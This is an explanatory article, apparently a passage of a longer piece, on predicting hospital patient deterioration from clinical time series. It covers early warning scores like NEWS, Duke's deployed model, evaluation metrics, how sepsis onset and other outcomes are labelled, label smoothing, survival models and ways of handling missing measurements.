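# Predicting patient deterioration from clinical time series: the task, its data problems and how models are evaluated

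## Deterioration in hospital and the scores used to detect it

Clinical deterioration is a worsening in a hospital patient's condition that leads to an event such as death, cardiac arrest, organ failure or an unplanned transfer to intensive care. Hospitals try to catch it with early warning scores, numbers that summarise a patient's current risk. A nurse can work out the simplest scores on paper from one set of vital signs (pulse, blood pressure, breathing rate and so on). Software computes the more elaborate ones from the electronic health record (EHR), which stores time-stamped vital signs, laboratory results and nursing assessments. These measurements, in order, form a clinical time series. The prediction task is to estimate, from the series so far, how likely the patient is to deteriorate within a set period, often the next 12 or 24 hours.

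*Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) reports that up to 5% of hospital patients deteriorate. In its data, from seven hospitals of the Yale New Haven system in the north-eastern United States, 16,693 of 362,926 stays (4.6%) included a death on a ward or a transfer from a ward to intensive care. The share of stays with such a transfer ranged from 1.3% at one campus to 5.5% at another.

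The risk of deterioration is higher after an emergency admission, after surgery and during recovery from critical illness, according to *Patient and family-initiated escalation of care*. Age also matters, but how much depends on the outcome measured. Nissen, Candel and colleagues (2022), in *The impact of age on predictive performance of national early warning score*, followed 14,809 adults who came to Danish emergency departments. In-hospital mortality was 0.6% among those under 65 and 6.5% among those over 80. Rates of admission to intensive care differed little between these groups (2.5% and 3.0%), perhaps because doctors offer intensive care to fewer of the very old.

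Patients on a ward seldom deteriorate abruptly. *Nurse worry as a trigger for rapid response team activation improving outcomes* puts the first physiological signs between a few minutes and eight hours before the critical event. *Implementation of a Rapid Response System in a University Hospital* argues that hospitals have usually had these signs available but lacked a reliable way to act on them. Only about 22% of patients whose heart stops in hospital survive to discharge, according to a figure cited by Duke University's health innovation institute, DIHI. Edelson and colleagues point to studies in which delayed escalation was associated with more deaths and longer stays, and in which moving patients to intensive care within four to six hours of the first clear signs seemed to help. Those studies compared patients who happened to move early with patients who happened to move late, and the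 two groups may have differed in other ways. Still, they suggest as a rough guide that a warning is most useful if it comes some hours ahead.

### Wards, intensive care and rapid response teams

In an intensive care unit, a nurse typically looks after one or two patients, and monitors record heart rhythm, blood pressure and oxygen continuously. On a general ward, a nurse has several patients and takes their vital signs on rounds. In Britain, the Royal College of Physicians' *Chart 4* (2017) sets the minimum frequency of these checks according to the patient's latest total on the National Early Warning Score (NEWS), a public points table for vital signs. Patients with 0 points need a check every 12 hours, so they can go unmeasured overnight. Those with 1 to 4 points need one every four to six hours, those with 5 or 6 need one every hour, and those with 7 or more need continuous monitoring.

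Electronic charts hold more data than this suggests, because they also include laboratory results and extra checks. Churpek, Carey and colleagues (2025) found a median of 46 observations per stay across 1.8 million admissions to 21 American hospitals (*Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5*). The median stay was 72 hours, so there was roughly one new entry every hour and a half. However, an entry may be a single laboratory value, without a new pulse or blood pressure reading. Continuous monitoring of every ward patient would remove the gaps between readings, but there is little evidence on whether the benefit would outweigh the false alarms and the cost.

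Many hospitals have a rapid response team of critical-care staff whom ward staff can call to a deteriorating patient outside intensive care. AHRQ PSNet, the patient-safety site of the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, distinguishes doctor-led medical emergency teams from teams built around a critical care nurse and a respiratory therapist. It also describes critical care outreach teams, which visit high-risk ward patients before anyone calls, follow up people who have just left intensive care and teach ward staff. Early warning scores are used largely to decide when to call such a team and which patients it should visit without being called.

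### NEWS, worked through for one patient

The Royal College of Physicians first published NEWS in 2012 so that staff moving between British hospitals would not have to learn a new score in each one. It revised the table in *National Early Warning Score (NEWS) 2* (2017), which its web guide, *The National Early Warning Score*, still lists as the latest version. NEWS covers six vital signs and the use of supplemental oxygen. Each sign scores from 0 points in its healthy range to 3 when it is most abnormal, and the nurse adds up the points. The college's working party based the points on a review of older scores and adjusted them by clinical opinion. It chose the alert thresholds after checking how often each total would trigger an alert and how well it predicted death in hospital.

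Take a patient who is alert and breathing room air, with a slight fever and a fastish pulse.

| Sign | Patient's value | Band in the NEWS table | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respiratory rate (per minute) | 22 | 21–24 | 2 |
| Oxygen saturation (%) | 94 | 94–95 | 1 |
| Air or oxygen | Air | Air | 0 |
| Temperature (°C) | 38.5 | 38.1–39.0 | 1 |
| Systolic blood pressure (mmHg) | 105 | 101–110 | 1 |
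| Pulse (per minute) | 112 | 111–130 | 2 |
| Consciousness | Alert | Alert | 0 |
| **Total** | | | **7** |

A score of seven or more triggers an emergency response. The nurse must immediately inform a member of the medical team who is a specialist registrar or more senior. A team with critical-care skills, including advanced airway management, then assesses the patient and considers moving them to a high-dependency or intensive care unit.

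No single reading in that table is alarming. Serious illness tends to disturb several signs together, which is the reason for adding up their scores. The Royal College of Physicians notes that a patient can reach 12 points without one extreme value, and a rule that required one would miss such a patient. NEWS also has a rule for single extreme values, under which a lone score of 3 calls for an urgent review by a ward doctor. The College ranks this below a total of 5, the threshold for an urgent response.

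A small change in one measurement can change the required response. With a pulse of 110 instead of 112, the same patient has 6 points, and the response drops from emergency to urgent. If instead a nurse starts oxygen and the saturation rises to 97%, the patient loses one point for saturation and gains two for the oxygen, for a total of 8. The score adds points for oxygen deliberately, because needing it is itself a sign of risk. The 2017 revision added a second saturation scale for people who chronically retain carbon dioxide, usually because of lung disease, and whose target saturation is only 88–92%. On that scale, 94% on room air scores 0, and the total is 6. Churpek and colleagues compared their model with the 2012 version because choosing between the scales takes a clinician's judgement at the time, which is hard to reconstruct from old records.

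NEWS also omits trends and age. The total reflects only the latest readings, so a pulse of 112 scores two points whether it has climbed from 70 since breakfast or stayed at 112 all week. To address this, the College tells staff to follow the trend of totals on the chart. The College was not convinced that the score needed age, but Nissen and colleagues found that NEWS alone severely underestimated the risk of death in patients over 80, and that adding age removed the error. Adding age did not improve predictions of intensive care admission. The College bars the use of NEWS in children under 16 and in pregnancy, and it tells staff that their concern about a patient always overrides a reassuring total.

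### From chart entry to bedside at Duke

Duke's hospitals in North Carolina first tried automating NEWS. DIHI reports that the alerts did not reduce unexpected intensive care transfers or deaths, and that they wore out the nurses. Duke replaced the alerts with a basic logistic regression (a weighted sum of inputs, converted into a probability) inside its Epic record system. A machine-learning model then went live at Duke University Hospital on 28 May 2025, after a trial run on data from 2024. It covers intermediate and step-down units, which care for patients too sick for a general ward but not sick enough for intensive care.

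Suppose the patient with 7 points is in one of those beds. A nurse enters the new vital signs in the chart. Every 20 minutes, the software pulls any new data and recalculates the patient's risk of deteriorating within the next 12 hours. If the risk is above a preset threshold, the system sends a page to the phone of the charge nurse on the hospital's Patient Response Team. The message contains the patient's record number and bed, the word "HIGH" and the time of the calculation. It doesn't include a reason, but Duke is testing whether to add flags for recent clinical findings that might explain why the patient is getting worse. After a page, the system sends nothing more about that patient for six hours.

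DIHI describes the staff's part of the process most fully for Duke Raleigh Hospital, where the model went live in January 2026. A nurse from the rounding team reads the chart and briefly assesses the patient at the bedside. If the patient is actively deteriorating, the nurse calls a rapid response and confers with the attending physician, who brings in critical care as needed. If there is only cause for concern, the nurse tells the first-call physician and the patient's own nurse. In either case, the patient goes on the rounding list for the next 24 hours, and the rounding nurse writes a note in the record.

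With NEWS, the nurse who took the readings sees the total and calls for help. At Duke, the alert instead goes to someone elsewhere in the building, who must first find out what the bedside nurse may already know.

By mid-April 2026, the system at Duke University Hospital had sent 3,966 pages about 1,437 stays, or nearly three per stay. DIHI reports 8.7 pages a day, but dividing the total by the whole period gives about 12. The lower figure probably describes the months after the team lengthened the quiet period from four hours to six and excluded patients on comfort care. At Duke Regional Hospital, staff logged 119 notifications in the first three months of 2026, before going live, and began comparing them with actual emergencies. They planned to choose cut-offs based on both the model's accuracy and the number of patients their nurses could visit. Duke is still studying whether the system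 prevents deterioration.

Three commercial scores recur in the research on American hospitals:

- The Epic Deterioration Index (EDI) comes with the Epic record system, and hundreds of hospitals use it. Gallo, Shieh and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*, describe it as a form of logistic regression that turns 31 measures into a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes.
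- The Rothman Index runs the other way: 100 is best, and the number falls as the patient worsens. It draws on 26 variables, among them nursing assessments and heart rhythm, according to *Evaluation of Clinical Predictors for Major Outcomes in Patients Hospitalized With COVID-19*.
- eCART, in its fifth version, feeds 97 inputs, trends included, into a large set of small decision trees, each of which corrects the errors of those before it. It predicts ward death or transfer to intensive care within 24 hours, and the US Food and Drug Administration has cleared it.

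Their accuracy varies widely, and a more complex score is not always a better one.

### Sensitivity, specificity, PPV and AUROC

Evaluating any of these scores starts with counting its right and wrong alerts. Edelson and colleagues report these counts for NEWS at Yale, using a threshold of 7 points. They count a stay as an alert if the patient's score reached 7 at any time before the first deterioration, or before discharge if the patient did not deteriorate.

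| | Deteriorated | Did not deteriorate | All stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEWS reached 7 | 11,238 | 40,253 | 51,491 |
| NEWS stayed below 7 | 5,455 | 305,980 | 311,435 |
| All stays | 16,693 | 346,233 | 362,926 |

Sensitivity is the share of deteriorating patients for whom the score triggers an alert, here 11,238 of 16,693 (67.3%). Specificity is the share of the other patients for whom it triggers no alert, here 305,980 of 346,233 (88.4%). Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of alerts that are correct, here 11,238 of 51,491 (21.8%). Nearly four in five alerts were false despite the high specificity, because patients who did not deteriorate outnumbered those who did by about twenty to one. PPV therefore depends on how common deterioration is. If deterioration were half as common, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a PPV of about 12%.

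Lowering the threshold detects more deteriorating patients but causes more false alarms. At 5 points, NEWS detects 84.2% of the deteriorating patients, but the number of stays with an alert more than doubles, to 115,301. Specificity falls to 70.8% and PPV to 12.2%.

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) does not depend on choosing a threshold. The curve plots sensitivity against the false positive rate, which is 1 minus specificity, at every possible threshold. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive case has a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting as half. Random scores give 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. NEWS had an AUROC of 0.829 at Yale. The AUROC measures only ranking, so a hospital cannot tell from it how many pages its nurses will get.

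A score's measured performance depends as much on the unit of counting as on the formula. The table above counts stays, and a patient has dozens of chances to reach 7 during a long stay. When Edelson and colleagues instead took one random moment from each stay and looked 24 hours ahead, the same score and threshold in the same patients had a sensitivity of 31.5%, a specificity of 98.5% and a PPV of 19.1%.

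## Defining the event to be predicted and labelling the data

At Yale, Edelson and colleagues found NEWS twice as sensitive when they counted whole stays as when they counted single moments. Anyone who trains a model has to make the same kind of choice, because hospital records aren't already divided into examples with right answers. Developers create the examples by choosing prediction times *t*, for instance every hour, and a prediction horizon *h*, which is how far ahead the model predicts. At each *t*, the model may use only the data available by then. The label, or right answer, is 1 if the event happens after *t* and no later than *t* + *h*, and 0 otherwise.

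If a patient spends 48 hours in hospital and moves from a ward to intensive care at hour 40, hourly predictions from hour 0 to hour 39 turn the stay into 40 examples.

| Horizon | Hours with label 1 | Positive examples | Hours with label 0 | Negative examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 34–39 | 6 | 0–33 | 34 |
| 24 hours | 16–39 | 24 | 0–15 | 16 |

At hour 20, the same data are a negative example for a 6-hour model and a positive one for a 24-hour model. The longer horizon gives staff more time to act, but it also labels some hours positive before there is any sign of the event. If the patient deteriorated because of a sudden bleed at hour 30, for example, nothing in the chart at hour 16 could have revealed it. The extra positives also add less information than the same number of independent examples would, because all 24 positives come from one patient and one transfer, and neighbouring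 hours contain nearly the same data.

A patient who goes home well after 48 hours adds 48 negative hourly examples, so positives are scarce even in intensive care. Sadanandan (2026), in *Multimodal Deep Learning for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration in the ICU*, labelled each hour by whether the patient would die, start a vasopressor (a drug that raises blood pressure) or go on a ventilator within 24 hours. One of these events occurred in 48% of stays, yet only 2.8% of the hourly examples were positive. Part of the gap probably arises because only new starts counted, and some patients were already on these treatments by hour 6, when predictions began. The 2.8% figure is also doubtful, because the paper reports 5.7 million examples, but 74,822 stays with hourly predictions from hour 6 to hour 48 would give at most 3.2 million.

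### After the event, at discharge and under comfort care

Applying the rule mechanically to the patient above would label the eight hours remaining after the transfer 0, since no second transfer follows, and teach the model that very sick patients are safe. The usual remedy is to stop making examples at the event. Some events, such as circulatory failure, can end and recur. In *Dynamic Survival Analysis for Early Event Prediction*, Yèche, Burger and colleagues (2024) make no predictions during such an event and start a new series of examples once it ends, keeping the earlier measurements as history.

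Discharge can also cut the prediction window short. If a patient goes home at hour 48, the 24-hour window for a prediction at hour 30 runs to hour 54, and the hospital has no record of the last six hours. This affects 23 of the 48 hourly predictions at *h* = 24 and five at *h* = 6. Developers can label these examples 0, which is correct if the target is an event in hospital and nearly correct if few patients collapse just after leaving. They can also drop the examples, but then the training data include less from patients at their healthiest.

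The choice of outcome matters more if someone reads the score as a general forecast of survival. *The Effect of Outcome Selection on the Performance of Prediction Models* reports that, in patients with suspected sepsis, models built to predict death in hospital had an AUROC of 0.88 for that outcome but 0.81 for death within 90 days.

Patients under comfort care are treated to relieve symptoms rather than to prolong life. Their deaths are expected, so an alert seldom helps, and they rarely go to intensive care, so a label based on transfers would record no deterioration while they are dying. One option is to create no examples after the comfort-care order, but the hours before it still need labels. Suppose a patient worsens at hour 20, moves to comfort care at hour 24 and dies on the ward at hour 60. A label for death or transfer to intensive care within the next 24 hours would be 0 at every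 hour up to the order, even though the patient deteriorated badly.

A label that counts only deaths in hospital treats patients who leave for a hospice as survivors. *Mortality and antibiotic timing in deep learning-derived surviving sepsis campaign risk groups* instead counts a move to hospice care together with death. This suits a study of how ill patients were, but would be less suitable for a rapid response team, since patients moving to hospice care may not want the team's treatment.

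### Bodily states and staff decisions

Developers use several outcomes as the event, and some of them record what staff did more than what happened in the patient's body.

| Outcome | What marks it in the record | What else it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Death | Time of death | Decisions to limit treatment |
| Cardiac arrest | Record of a resuscitation attempt | Orders not to resuscitate |
| Transfer to intensive care | Change of bed | Free beds, admission policy, the doctor's judgement |
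| Start of a vasopressor or ventilator | First dose or intubation | How readily staff start treatment |
| Organ failure | Test results or vital signs beyond a cut-off | Whether staff took the measurement |
| Sepsis | Organ failure plus orders for cultures and antibiotics | Measurement, and whether staff suspected infection |

Transfer to intensive care is a staff decision, whereas death, cardiac arrest and organ failure are bodily states, even if the record captures them imperfectly. Staff might transfer a patient in a hospital with empty beds but keep the same patient on the ward in a full one, so a model trained on transfers learns local admission policy along with physiology. In the Danish emergency departments that Nissen and colleagues studied, such a model would give patients over 80 barely higher risk scores than patients under 65, even though the older patients died at a far higher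 rate.

Treatment depends on habit and staffing as well as the patient's condition. Ginestra, Kohn and colleagues found, in *Association of time of day with delays in antimicrobial initiation*, that ward patients whose sepsis began overnight waited four times as long for treatment as those whose sepsis began during the day. If the first antimicrobial dose were the label for sepsis, the event would come hours later for a night-time patient than for a daytime patient in the same condition.

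Staff decisions still have the practical advantage of leaving a clear time in the record. In *Temporal Label Smoothing for Early Event Prediction*, Yèche, Pace and colleagues (2022) first tried to predict respiratory failure in intensive care, but the label was so ambiguous that every method they tested performed close to chance. They got usable results when they predicted the start of mechanical ventilation instead. Staff decisions are also more common than deaths, and labelling only deaths would miss patients whom intensive care saved.

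Many developers combine several outcomes into one, as eCART does with death on the ward and transfer to intensive care. The most common outcome then has the most influence on the model's score. In Sadanandan's data, 38% of stays involved vasopressors and 26% involved a ventilator, but only 7.5% ended in death in intensive care. A model could score well on the combined outcome mainly by predicting who would get vasopressors, yet be mediocre at predicting death.

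### How software dates the onset of sepsis

Sepsis is harder to label than any of these because the usual rule combines the patient's physical state with staff decisions. *The Third International Consensus Definitions for Sepsis and Septic Shock (Sepsis-3)* (Singer, Deutschman and colleagues, 2016) defines sepsis as life-threatening organ dysfunction caused by a dysregulated response to infection. The working rule, known as Sepsis-3, requires suspected infection and an acute rise of at least 2 points in the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA), which scores each of six systems from 0 to 4: lungs, clotting, liver, circulation, brain and kidneys.

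*Subtle variation in sepsis-III definitions markedly influences predictive performance* (Cohen, Foster and colleagues, 2024) explains how software can apply this rule to a record. The software treats a blood culture and a course of antibiotics as evidence that staff suspected infection if the antibiotics follow the culture within 72 hours or the culture follows the antibiotics within 24 hours. It takes the time of the earlier event as the time of suspicion, then looks for the SOFA rise in a window around it.

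*Impact of the updated SOFA-2 score on sepsis diagnosis and prognosis* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a window from 48 hours before infection is suspected to 24 hours after. An organ with no measurements gets 0 points, the score of a healthy organ. This assumption probably matters more on wards, since *The Japanese Clinical Practice Guidelines for Management of Sepsis and Septic Shock* warn that SOFA can be hard to assess outside intensive care.

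Even the antibiotic requirement varies. Cohen and colleagues require two doses within 96 hours. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, which evaluates a sepsis alert at the University of California San Diego, requires at least four days of intravenous treatment. This stricter rule excludes patients whose doctors suspected infection but soon changed their minds.

Sepsis-3 also does not specify the time of onset. Suppose staff take a blood culture at hour 20 and give antibiotics at hour 22, and the patient's SOFA score has risen by 2 points at hour 26. Onset could be the time of suspected infection (hour 20), the time of organ dysfunction (hour 26) or the earlier of the two (hour 20). With a 6-hour horizon, onset at hour 20 makes hours 14 to 19 positive and onset at hour 26 makes hours 20 to 25 positive, so the two sets of labels have no positive hours in common.

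Cohen and colleagues trained three kinds of model for each definition of sepsis, using intensive care records from a Boston hospital. The number of admissions labelled as sepsis ranged from 867 to 2,178, depending on the definition.

| Onset | Boosted trees | Neural network | Cox survival model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organ dysfunction | 0.832 | 0.805 | 0.799 |
| Suspicion of infection | 0.869 | 0.856 | 0.844 |
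| Whichever came first | 0.829 | 0.793 | 0.780 |

These AUROCs varied about as much with the choice of onset definition as with the choice of model. The weakest model scored higher on the easiest definition than the strongest model did on the hardest. Much of this effect arose because Cohen and colleagues excluded patients whose sepsis began within four hours of admission, and each definition excluded different people. When they applied the strictest exclusion to every definition, the neural network's AUROCs were almost equal, at 0.796, 0.805 and 0.793. The boosted trees still did best when onset was set at the suspicion of infection, with an AUROC of 0.851. A published AUROC for sepsis is therefore hard to interpret without both the onset definition and the exclusions.

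The definition is also changing. An international revision of the score, SOFA-2, appeared in October 2025 with new rules for breathing support and urine output, among other things. Zhu and colleagues applied both versions to 74,615 intensive care patients with suspected infection. Both gave the same sepsis label to 90% of patients, while 6.8% had sepsis only under SOFA-2 and 3.5% only under the original. Among patients with sepsis under both versions, the onset fell in the same hour for only 61%. In the smaller cohort of *A Comparative Evaluation of SIRS, NEWS2, SOFA, and the Novel SOFA-2 Score*, the revision reduced the number of sepsis cases from 269 to 249. A hospital's sepsis rate may therefore rise or fall when it updates its labels, even if its patients are no different.

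### When clinicians would have treated

A precise onset time may still be too late to be useful. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* (Weissman, Hubbard and colleagues, 2025), 153 clinicians at three American medical centres read vignettes drawn from eight real cases of sepsis. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 8.8). A model that perfectly predicted this onset six hours ahead would send its first alert about an hour after the average respondent would have started treatment.

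The gap may be smaller at the bedside, because someone reading a survey vignette is more likely to expect trouble than a nurse with several patients. All eight cases were sepsis, so the survey didn't measure how many patients without sepsis the same clinicians would have treated. But it undermines the assumption that predicting Sepsis-3 onset amounts to predicting when a patient needs antibiotics.

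Using the first dose of antibiotics as the label would bring it closer to the treatment decision, but the label would then reflect clinicians' disagreements about when to treat. *A Quantitative Study of Decision Thresholds for Initiation of Antibiotics* (2023), evidently an analysis of the same survey, used a separate model to estimate the probability of infection at each hour of the vignettes. Clinicians started treatment at an average probability of 69%, with thresholds of 55% for the most severely ill patients and 84% for the least ill. Specialists in infectious disease waited for the highest probability and emergency clinicians for the lowest, and more experienced clinicians treated sooner. Some of this variation is sound judgement, since delay is more harmful to a very sick patient, but the differences between specialties are harder to justify as part of a label.

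### One sepsis model under three definitions

Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, kept the model fixed and changed only the definition of sepsis. They studied the second version of the Epic Sepsis Model (ESM), a proprietary score separate from the Epic Deterioration Index. Each health system trains this version on its own patients. Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals in the north-eastern United States, trained it with Sepsis-3 labels on about 250,000 encounters from 2023. The model then scored patients every 15 minutes from March to August 2024, with the results hidden from staff.

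In 198,494 encounters, Dutta and colleagues compared those scores with three sepsis definitions: Sepsis-3, SEP-1 and the Adult Sepsis Event (ASE). SEP-1, which American hospitals use for quality reporting, combines organ dysfunction with older criteria for inflammation, such as a fast pulse or abnormal temperature. ASE, which the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention designed for surveillance, requires sustained antibiotic treatment and organ dysfunction at about the same time.

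| | Sepsis-3 | SEP-1 | ASE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 5,832 (2.9%) | 2,366 (1.2%) | 3,881 (2.0%) |
| AUROC | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| AUPRC | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| PPV | 11.4% | 6.8% | 5.9% |
| Median lead time | 3.4 hours | 4.5 hours | 1.4 hours |

The AUPRC, or area under the precision–recall curve, summarises PPV across all levels of sensitivity. The last two rows depend on a threshold, which Dutta and colleagues chose to balance sensitivity against false positives.

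They conclude that the model performed best on Sepsis-3, the definition it was trained on. Its AUPRC and PPV were highest there, but both measures rise when the outcome is more common. Random scores would have an AUPRC equal to the share of encounters with sepsis. The model's AUPRC was about 8 times that baseline on Sepsis-3, 13 times on SEP-1 and 6 times on ASE. Its AUROC was also highest on SEP-1, followed by Sepsis-3 and then ASE.

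The lead times, measured from the first alert to the onset of sepsis, largely reflect when each definition places the onset. The median time from arrival to onset was 1.7 hours under ASE, 4.1 under Sepsis-3 and 5.8 under SEP-1, and the lead times follow the same order. The same alert has a longer lead time if the definition places the onset later, so a longer lead time does not necessarily mean that staff receive the alert earlier.

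The AUROCs are also higher because 68% of the encounters were emergency visits that ended without admission, which gave the models many easy negatives. Among patients admitted through the emergency department, the task was much harder and the AUROC still depended on the definition, at 0.75 for Sepsis-3, 0.84 for SEP-1 and 0.69 for ASE.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* instead compares the time of the model's prediction with the time clinicians recognised sepsis, judged by their orders for antibiotics, lactate tests and cultures. At four health systems, this version of the ESM flagged the cases it caught a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians recognised them. This comparison is closer to what a hospital wants to know, although a model that uses signs of clinicians' suspicion can flag sepsis before they place these orders without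 detecting anything they didn't already suspect.

### Smoothed labels

Even with an agreed event, the label jumps from 0 to 1 at an arbitrary moment. With a 6-hour horizon, the patient who moves to intensive care at hour 40 has a label of 0 at hour 33 and 1 at hour 34, though little may have changed in between. The 2022 paper by Yèche and colleagues found that models made most of their errors around this boundary. Its remedy, temporal label smoothing, replaces the jump with a curve that rises as the event approaches. In the version that worked best, the curve starts at 0 when the event is 2*h* away and reaches 1 at the event. With *u* hours to go, the label is

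q = (e^(−γu) − e^(−2γh)) / (1 − e^(−2γh))

where γ sets how steeply the curve rises. With *h* = 6 and γ = 0.2, the label is 0 at hour 28, 0.17 at hour 33, 0.23 at hour 34, 0.50 at hour 37 and 0.80 at hour 39. The training penalty is smallest when the model's output equals the label, so the model no longer pays heavily for being unsure near the boundary. It pays most for missing an event that is about to happen.

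Yèche and colleagues tested this on two intensive care datasets, setting the alert threshold so that half of all positive predictions were correct. For circulatory failure within 12 hours, the share of events caught rose from 82.8% with ordinary labels to 92.5% with smoothed labels. The best alternative designed for the same task, a model that predicts several horizons at once, caught 85.2%. It missed 303 of the 2,045 events, compared with 152 for the model trained on smoothed labels. For death within 24 hours, smoothing raised the share caught only from 69.7% to 71.8%. A model trained on smoothed labels also no longer estimates the probability of an event within *h* hours, so its output needs recalibration before anyone reads it as a risk.

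### Models of time to event

A survival model drops the yes-or-no question and estimates when the event will come. For each future hour *k*, it estimates the hazard λ(*k*), the probability that the event happens in that hour if it hasn't happened before. The risk within *h* hours is 1 minus the probability of getting through every hour safely:

F(h) = 1 − (1 − λ(1)) × (1 − λ(2)) × … × (1 − λ(h))

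If the hazard is 1% in every hour, the risk is 5.9% over 6 hours and 21.4% over 24, so a model that predicts hourly hazard can give the risk over either period. It also distinguishes patients whom a 24-hour label would group together. A patient with a hazard of 6% in each of the next four hours and none afterwards has a 24-hour risk of about 22%, but needs a visit much sooner than one whose hazard stays at 1%.

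Survival models also handle discharge more neatly. If a patient goes home at hour 48, the model treats the 18 hours after a prediction at hour 30 as free of the event and anything later as unknown. Statisticians call this censoring. The standard method assumes that patients who leave have the same future risk as similar patients who stay. This is doubtful in a hospital, where doctors send patients home because they are getting better or to a hospice because they are dying.

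The gains from this extra detail have depended on how developers use it. The Cox model, a classic survival method, came last under all three sepsis definitions that Cohen and colleagues tried. In 2024, Yèche and colleagues found that survival training on intensive care data was unstable at first. In ordinary classification, an event gives a run of positive hourly labels, but in survival training it gave only one positive hour among many negative ones at each prediction time. Distant, hard-to-predict events also dominated the training. After they adjusted the model's starting values and ignored everything beyond the horizon, the model matched ordinary classifiers hour by hour. Giving priority to alerts whose risk lay in the nearest hours helped more, raising the AUPRC for whole events by up to 11 percentage points.

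## Irregular measurements, missing values and recording errors

Hourly predictions need hourly inputs, but hospital measurements are not all recorded hourly. For example, over 12 hours on a ward, a nurse checks one patient's pulse and blood pressure every four hours. At 16:00 the pulse has jumped, so the nurse calls a doctor. The doctor orders a blood lactate test, because high lactate can mean that tissues are short of oxygen, then gives fluids and later repeats the test.

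| Time | Pulse (per minute) | Systolic blood pressure (mmHg) | Lactate (mmol/L) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 08:00 | 84 | 126 | |
| 12:00 | 92 | 118 | |
| 16:00 | 112 | 11 | |
| 16:40 | | | 3.6 |
| 19:10 | | | 2.4 |
| 20:00 | 104 | 108 | |

The blood pressure of 11 is probably a number between 110 and 119 with its last digit missing. If it stayed in the data, it would add 3 points to the patient's NEWS for very low blood pressure and call for an urgent review. Developers usually delete such outliers. Burger, Sergeev and colleagues (2024) did so when they merged hospital records from three continents for *Towards Foundation Models for Critical Care Time Series*. Here, deletion leaves a gap at the hour when the patient was getting worse.

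### Five ways to turn the chart into model inputs

Hourly binning gives each hour one row and averages repeated readings of the same variable within that hour. From 08:00 to 20:00 this patient has 13 rows and three variables, or 39 cells, and 30 of them are empty after the faulty blood pressure is removed. Binning keeps the timing to within an hour but loses the order of events inside each hour. The pulse at 16:00 and the first lactate at 16:40 land in the same row, although the pulse prompted the lactate test. Binning can also let future data into a prediction. A prediction made at 16:10 from the complete 16:00 row would use the 16:40 lactate, although the blood had not yet been drawn.

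Many models can't accept an empty cell. The next table shows how common ways of handling empty cells change the lactate column, assuming a normal value of 1.0 and an average of 2.2 across all lactates the hospital measured.

| Row | Binned only | Last value carried forward | Filled with mean | Filled with normal value | Mask | Hours since last test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | empty | empty | 2.2 | 1.0 | 0 | no test yet |
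| 16:00 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 1 | 0 |
| 17:00 | empty | 3.6 | 2.2 | 1.0 | 0 | 1 |
| 18:00 | empty | 3.6 | 2.2 | 1.0 | 0 | 2 |
| 19:00 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 1 | 0 |
| 20:00 | empty | 2.4 | 2.2 | 1.0 | 0 | 1 |

Carrying the last value forward is roughly what a doctor does when reading a chart, except that the doctor also notices how old the value is. In the 18:00 row, a lactate of 3.6 looks like a new result, even though the patient has had fluids since it was measured. The deleted blood pressure would become 118, the reading from noon. That is harmless if the true value was 111, but it would hide the danger if the reading failed because the pressure was too low to measure. The method also can't fill in values before the first test, so developers have to combine it with another.

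Filling missing values with the mean ignores the patient's own results. At 17:00 it makes the lactate fall from 3.6 to 2.2, which suggests a recovery that nobody observed. The mean is also too high for the many patients who never needed the test, because it comes from patients whose doctors thought the test was worth ordering. A normal value is usually closer to the truth for those patients, but it makes an untested sick patient look healthy.

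A mask is an extra column that contains 1 where staff took a measurement and 0 where they did not. It distinguishes a measured lactate of 1.0 from an assumed one. Another column can record the time since the last test, which shows how old a carried-forward value is. Together they recover most of the information lost by filling in missing values, but they add two columns per variable and make the model depend on local testing habits. Burger and colleagues also stored their data as triplets of time, variable and value, which need no filling and suit networks built for irregular data.

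Some researchers exclude patients with too many missing values. *Prognostic value of 48-h reassessment of a laboratory-derived frailty index* tested a sepsis model on patients from a second hospital, and this exclusion left 328 of 722. The remaining patients had more organ dysfunction, higher lactate and higher mortality than those excluded, so the model was tested on a sicker group than the one it was meant for.

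*Preserving Informative Presence* (Sim, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of filling in missing inputs to a commercial Korean ward score, which predicts death, cardiac arrest or unplanned transfer to intensive care within six hours. The data covered 6,039 stays, 217 of them with an event. The score normally carries the last value forward and uses a normal value where there is no earlier value, which gave an AUROC of 0.918. Replacing the normal values with random draws from around the average measured result lowered it to 0.883. A more sophisticated method, which predicts each missing value from the patient's other data, gave the lowest AUROC, 0.827.

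Sim and colleagues, several of whom work for the company that makes the score, attribute the losses to the new values hiding information. But the score was presumably trained on data in which missing values were replaced with normal ones, so it might have done worse with any unfamiliar replacement values. Their other experiment avoids this problem. They trained one model on age and five vital signs, and a second that also received a flag for whether staff had ordered laboratory tests, but not the test results. Adding the flag raised the AUROC from 0.831 to 0.849.

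### Why measurements are missing

*Time-IMM* (2025), a collection of irregular time series from many fields, sorts the causes of irregularity into triggers, constraints and artefacts. In hospitals, a worried nurse may take an extra blood pressure reading (a trigger), a laboratory may run fewer tests at night (a constraint) and a monitor may lose its connection (an artefact). Only the lost connection causes missing data in the everyday sense, where a value should have been recorded but wasn't.

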